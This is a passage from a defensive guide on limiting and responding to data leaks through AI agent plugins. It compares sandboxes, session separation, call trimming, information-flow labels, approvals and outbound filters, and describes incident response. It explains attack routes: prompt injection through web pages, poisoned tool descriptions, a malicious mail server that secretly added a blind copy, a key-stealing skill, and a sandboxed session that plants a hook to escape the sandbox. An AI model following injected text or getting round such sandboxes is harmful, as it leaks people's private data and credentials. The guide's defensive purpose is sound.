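A team can also justify a number it measures on its own system. Suppose the heating company plants a canary in a test copy of its database, gives the agent 30 ordinary requests for emails to contractors, and finds the canary in 6 of the emails. The leak rate is 20%, with a plausible range of about 8% to 39%. That range is wide, but the figure describes the company's own model, middleware and plugins. The company can also repeat the test after a change to see whether the rate has fallen.

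## Limiting a leak and responding to one

Once the heating company has ranked its routes, it can start to close them. Data meets the available controls in roughly this order:

| Control | Effect on the direct route | Effect on the model-carried route | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer plugins, narrower permissions | Less data to send | Less data to carry | Lost functions |
| Sandbox | Limits what the plugin's code can read and contact | Little | Setup and upkeep |
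| Separate sessions | Little | Removes source-sink pairs | Staff move data by hand |
| Trimming calls | A remote operator receives less | The sink receives less | Some tasks fail |
| Labels and flow rules | None | Blocks forbidden transfers | Fewer completed tasks |
| User confirmation | None | Stops what the user notices | Attention |
| Outbound filter | Blocks unapproved addresses | Blocks unapproved addresses | Upkeep of the list |

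### Fewer plugins and narrower permissions

Removing a plugin closes every leak route through it, including any the team has missed. In the worked example, the analytics plugin could send its vendor everything the middleware holds, and the company would lose only some usage statistics by removing it. The company could also remove the weather plugin, since staff can look up the weather in a browser.

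The company can limit what data the remaining plugins' accounts can access. If the database plugin logs in with an account that can read names, addresses and boiler models but not payment notes, neither the plugin's code nor a misled model can fetch the notes about Dana Whitlock's dispute. An employee who needs the payment notes then has to open the database directly.

This control depends on the permissions that each service offers. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, points out that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. The company therefore has to set the limits in the service itself.

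### Sandboxes

A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out login keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

A product's sandbox may not cover its plugins. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the options for Claude Code, including these:

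| Option | Restricts shell commands | Restricts tool servers and hooks | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in command sandbox | Yes | No | Minimal to low |
| Sandbox runtime around the whole program | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Preconfigured development container | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| Virtual machine | Yes | Yes | High |

If a team turns on only the built-in sandbox, its local tool servers and hooks can still read the user's files and contact any address.

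A single boundary around the whole program has a different weakness, because everything inside shares the same files and permitted addresses. The file reader could still read the transcripts and contact any address the email server needs. The sandbox runtime can also wrap one tool server at a time, so the company can give its file reader access to one folder and no network. It cannot separate an in-process extension from the middleware. Only the outer boundary helps against the analytics plugin, and only if the vendor's address is not on the permitted list.

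The settings also need testing, because the runtime still starts if its settings file is missing. It then blocks network access and allows writes to very few folders, so a successful start does not prove that the company's own rules are in force. A sandboxed session that can write to Claude Code's configuration files can add a hook that runs outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic advises blocking writes to those files.

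A sandbox does not change what the middleware sends to the model's provider, nor does it stop the model from copying Whitlock's record from the database to the email tool.

### Separate sessions

The company can break that connection by loading the two tools in different sessions. The NSA recommends sorting tools into zones by the sensitivity of their data, with weather tools among those for public data and separate, controlled access to tools for health or financial records. The heating company could divide its plugins like this:

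| Session | Sources | Sinks | Source-sink pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer work | Customer database | Email | 1 |
| Job planning | File reader | Web fetch, weather | 2 |

The split reduces the six pairs to three. It removes the second-ranked route, from the database to web fetch, and web pages can no longer reach the session that holds customer records.

Keeping the sessions separate makes more work for staff. An employee who wants a forecast for Whitlock's town has to open the other session and type the town's name. If this becomes tedious, she may paste in the whole record, which again exposes it to a leak. A folder that both sessions can read creates the same risk.

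The NSA also recommends running tool servers locally when they process private data. In the worked example, another company operates the email server and sees every message. A local server would send mail straight to the mail host, and the heating company could sandbox the server and filter its traffic. But the heating company would have to install the server's security fixes itself.

### Trimming data before a call

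Even a well-separated session needs to send some data out. ToolMinimize, middleware that Li and Xu presented at a privacy conference in August 2026, rewrites each tool call to contain only what the tool needs.

Li and Xu first measured how much models share without it. They wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal information and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, all now old models. Depending on the model, 81% to 88% of tool calls included at least one private item that the tool did not need. Explicit privacy instructions lowered the rates to between 36% and 76%. All these rates are higher than in ordinary use because every request gave the model something private to disclose.

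One of their examples is a question about the weather near the user's oncologist at a named cancer hospital. The model sends the weather service the hospital's name and full address. ToolMinimize handles such a call in four steps:

1. It searches the arguments for ten categories of private data, such as health details and street addresses.
2. It calculates a privacy cost for the call.
3. It compares the arguments with the tool's declared inputs to decide what each field needs.
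4. It removes a field, makes it more general, replaces it with a placeholder or shortens it.

The privacy cost is a sum over the private items in the call:

`PC = Σ S × E × N`

| Term | Meaning | In the weather call |
|---|---|---|
| S | Sensitivity of the item, from 1 to 4 | Hospital name 4, street address 3, postcode 3 |
| E | Exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data contract | 1 |
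| N | 1 if the tool does not need the item, 0 if it does | 1 for all three |

The cost is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. After ToolMinimize shortens the location to "New York, NY", it is 0.

On 307 calls by three models, rewriting reduced the leak score by 81.2% to 92.0%, with a median delay of under two milliseconds. However, the score counts only the items that the software detects, and the rest pass through unchanged. By default, the software finds 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. With an optional language-analysis component, it finds 73.9%.

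Li and Xu also report that all the rewritten calls stayed valid, meaning the arguments had the right format and kept the fields marked as necessary. When they ran 20 tasks to the end, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four asked for maps, but ToolMinimize had removed the addresses.

The default version would not help with Whitlock's payment dispute. It treats the body of an email as necessary, so it gives the whole message a cost of zero and leaves it unchanged. An optional step uses a model to check whether the task needs each private item in the text, which adds about 0.8 seconds per call. With this step, the cost of all 21 emails and messages in the test fell to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model appears to determine both what to remove and what counts towards the cost.

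ToolMinimize does not try to detect hostile instructions, and it cannot affect files that a local plugin reads for itself.

### Labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them against a rule before each tool call. Software outside the model does the checking, so text on a hostile web page cannot override the rule. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft.

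FIDES uses two labels. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it. When the model combines several pieces of data, only people who may read all of them may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any piece is untrusted.

Suppose the contractor may read a job sheet but not Whitlock's record. After the agent has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are:

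{office, contractor} ∩ {office} = {office}

| What the agent has read | Who may read its output | Email to the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Job sheet | Office, contractor | Allowed |
| Job sheet and Whitlock's record | Office | Blocked, or referred to a person |

The rule permits an email only if every recipient is among the permitted readers. It also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answering emails reads one colleague's preview of the quarterly sales and another colleague's question about them. The second colleague has no right to see the figures yet, so the agent cannot send the reply by itself. A separate integrity rule protects against hostile text by blocking important actions that untrusted data has influenced.

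The labels are conservative because the middleware cannot tell which part of the context influenced the model's output. Once the agent has read Whitlock's record, the rule would block even an email containing only "Please come at two on Thursday". FIDES can avoid this by storing restricted data in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can answer questions about the contents. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for a hostile instruction or an account number.

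Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
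| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both follow the rules. Its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's, but the rules stopped every attack, while 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent.

Part of the loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent. Another part came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 points, and current models may do better still. The test is also better evidence about hostile text than about confidential records, because the researchers hid data from the model only for being untrusted, never for being private.

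Later studies measure other drawbacks of flow rules. *Flowsh* (2026) applies flow rules to the commands an agent runs. It took 25% to 34% longer and used 24% to 55% more tokens than a permissive version. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that enforcement reduces task completion more when tasks need more tool calls. The reduction is smaller when particular agents handle the sensitive calls, so separate sessions and flow rules work well together. *APPA* (2026) describes Prudentia, a system that shows the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around a block.

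Flow rules fail when a label is missing. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its kit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the heating company forgot to label its customer database, the rules would let the agent email the records to anyone.

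They also do not control what a plugin's own code does. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not cover attacks like the poisoned description in the WhatsApp demonstration. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* that most defences for agents make a similar assumption about the tools. None of the 11 defences they examined fully protected against both hostile data and untrustworthy tools.

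FIDES tracks data that the agent copies, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent contacts a debt collector only about customers who are behind on their payments, a call that contains just Whitlock's name still reveals the dispute.

### Asking the user

A confirmation dialog lets a person stop a leak that the rules allow. Tools in Microsoft's Agent Framework run without approval by default, but Microsoft advises developers to consider requiring approval for tools that send messages, return sensitive data or do something irreversible.

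Each approval request uses up some of the user's attention. An employee who approves 50 ordinary emails a day will probably not read the fifty-first closely. Flow rules can help by limiting approval requests to calls that would break a rule. *SPIDES* (2026) tested this with agents that use a web browser. The system blocked every attack on five models and asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. But the researchers assumed a user who could always tell a safe request from an unsafe one, so the result does not show how well real people would do.

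Microsoft suggests that the dialog show which data would reach new people and who those people are. A dialog that reads "This shares Dana Whitlock's payment record with an outside contractor" is easier to judge than a block of arguments that the user has to scroll through.

### Filtering what leaves the machine

Once the user approves a call and the plugin runs, only controls on its process or its traffic can stop a leak. The NSA recommends sending external connections through a filtering proxy, which permits only listed addresses and methods of access, or through data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing content for private data.

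An address filter works on both routes. It would have stopped rankaj, the fake weather skill, from sending out the stolen keys unless the web service that received them was on the list of allowed addresses. The company has to update the list whenever a plugin needs a new address. The filter is hard to apply to a web fetcher, which is of little use if it can reach only a few sites. That is another reason to keep the fetcher out of the session with customer records.

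An address filter checks where data is going but does not inspect the data. For example, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the requested hostname but does not decrypt the traffic, according to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation. If the allowed hosts include a file-sharing service, a plugin can upload Whitlock's record to a stranger's account there. A proxy that decrypts traffic could inspect the upload, but it would also handle everyone's private data and need protection itself.

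### Testing the controls on a hidden recipient

The postmark-mcp server, which added a blind copy to outgoing emails, is a hard test because it did its job and contacted only the service it needed. Suppose the heating company had run it with each control in place:

| Control | Effect on the blind copy |
|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | None, because the plugin needs permission to send email |
| Sandbox or list of permitted addresses | None, because the copy goes through Postmark |
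| Separate sessions | The copy leaves, but contains only data from that session |
| Trimming calls | The copy leaves without the details that trimming removed |
| Flow rules on the model's call | None, because the server adds the recipient afterwards |
| User confirmation | None, for the same reason |
| Recipient check on the outgoing request | Blocks it |

The recipient check has to sit between the server and Postmark. A proxy there decrypts the request, reads all the recipients (including those for blind copies), and compares them with the recipients in the model's call. The proxy should also refuse any email that does not correspond to a call, since the plugin could otherwise send the outsider a separate message. FIDES compares recipients with a list too, but it inspects the call before the server receives it, when the contractor is still the only recipient, so it would miss any the server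 adds.

This is possible only if the heating company runs the email server itself. If another company runs it, the request to Postmark never crosses the heating company's network. OpenAI tells plugin developers that their server-side code has no network restrictions beyond those of its host. The heating company could then only compare the mail service's log with its own calls, so it would find the copy only after it had been sent.

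A recipient check also takes work to build, because an email service, a chat service and a calendar each specify recipients differently. It makes most sense for the one or two sinks that carry the most sensitive data.

### Stopping the plugin and revoking credentials

If the team finds an unknown address in Postmark's log, it should stop the plugin on every machine before changing any passwords, because a running plugin could read the new ones. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of all agents and tools with their versions and patch history. The team can then quickly check which of its machines a public warning applies to. For example, OSV lists postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16.

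The team should save the plugin's files and logs as evidence before deleting anything. It should then look for whatever the plugin left behind, such as a separately installed program or a new hook in the agent's configuration.

The next step is to revoke credentials. Postmark advised affected users to consider changing any they might have sent by email during the attack. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) recommends assuming exposure and changing every credential ever sent through the server. This advice fits cases where the plugin's published code shows exactly what it took. If the team cannot be sure what the code did, it should revoke every credential the plugin could read, including saved logins, any stored in environment variables, and the plugin's own access key.

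A sandbox makes it much easier to work out which passwords may have leaked. If a file reader could open only one folder of job sheets, the team has to check only that folder for passwords. Without a sandbox, the leak could include every login on an employee's computer.

Revoking a credential means cancelling it with the service that issued it, because deleting it from a file doesn't disable copies that someone else already has. The team also has to cancel any refresh tokens.

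### Finding out what left

The evidence is in different places depending on the route:

| Suspected leak | Where to look | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model put data in a call | Tool-call log or transcript | What the recipient did with it |
| A local plugin sent data to its own address | Network log | The content, if encrypted |
| A plugin used an approved service | That service's own records | Messages the service no longer stores |
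| A remote server's operator copied data | The operator's records | Anything the operator does not disclose |

The NSA recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. A hash lets a team check whether a tool returned a particular document without storing another copy of it. The NSA adds that many MCP products keep no logs or record only minimal operational data.

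However, Microsoft warns developers never to log full messages in production, and OpenAI gives plugin developers similar advice. Investigators can use a log with exact parameters to determine what leaked, but the log is also another copy of every email. The heating company could keep full parameters only for calls to sinks, store them where no agent or plugin can read them, and delete them after a fixed period. A week would be too short, because the harmful Paperclip clones were available for about three weeks.

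If the logs cannot show what left, the team has to assume that the plugin sent everything it could read.

### Finding the remaining copies

Deleting a leaked secret from a repository does not delete it from the repository's forks, which are copies under other accounts. After Chen and colleagues reported secrets in published skills, developers removed them from 107 original repositories, but the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks. Several forks can copy the same repository, so this figure does not show how many of the 107 had leaking forks. Because copies can remain, the owner of a published key has to revoke it, even after deleting it everywhere she can.

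Malicious code also survives in forks. When a user reported a trading skill called bybit-trading, maintainers banned its publisher, but a search by name found four remaining forks. Chen and colleagues report that the code kept spreading. Because attackers rename their skills, a team should search for distinctive content or file hashes as well as names.

The company also has to search its own transcripts, logs, backups and shared folders for copies of the leaked data. Revoking a stolen token makes it harmless, but another plugin with access to the disk can still read a customer record in an old transcript. The company can ask the model's provider and any outside log service to delete any copies they hold. If it wants to use the plugin again, the corrected version needs the same re-approval as any other update.

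Most personal data cannot be revoked. The heating company can give Whitlock a new account number and warn her that a caller who knows about her boiler may not be from the company. It can ask whoever received her record to delete it, but it cannot check that they did.
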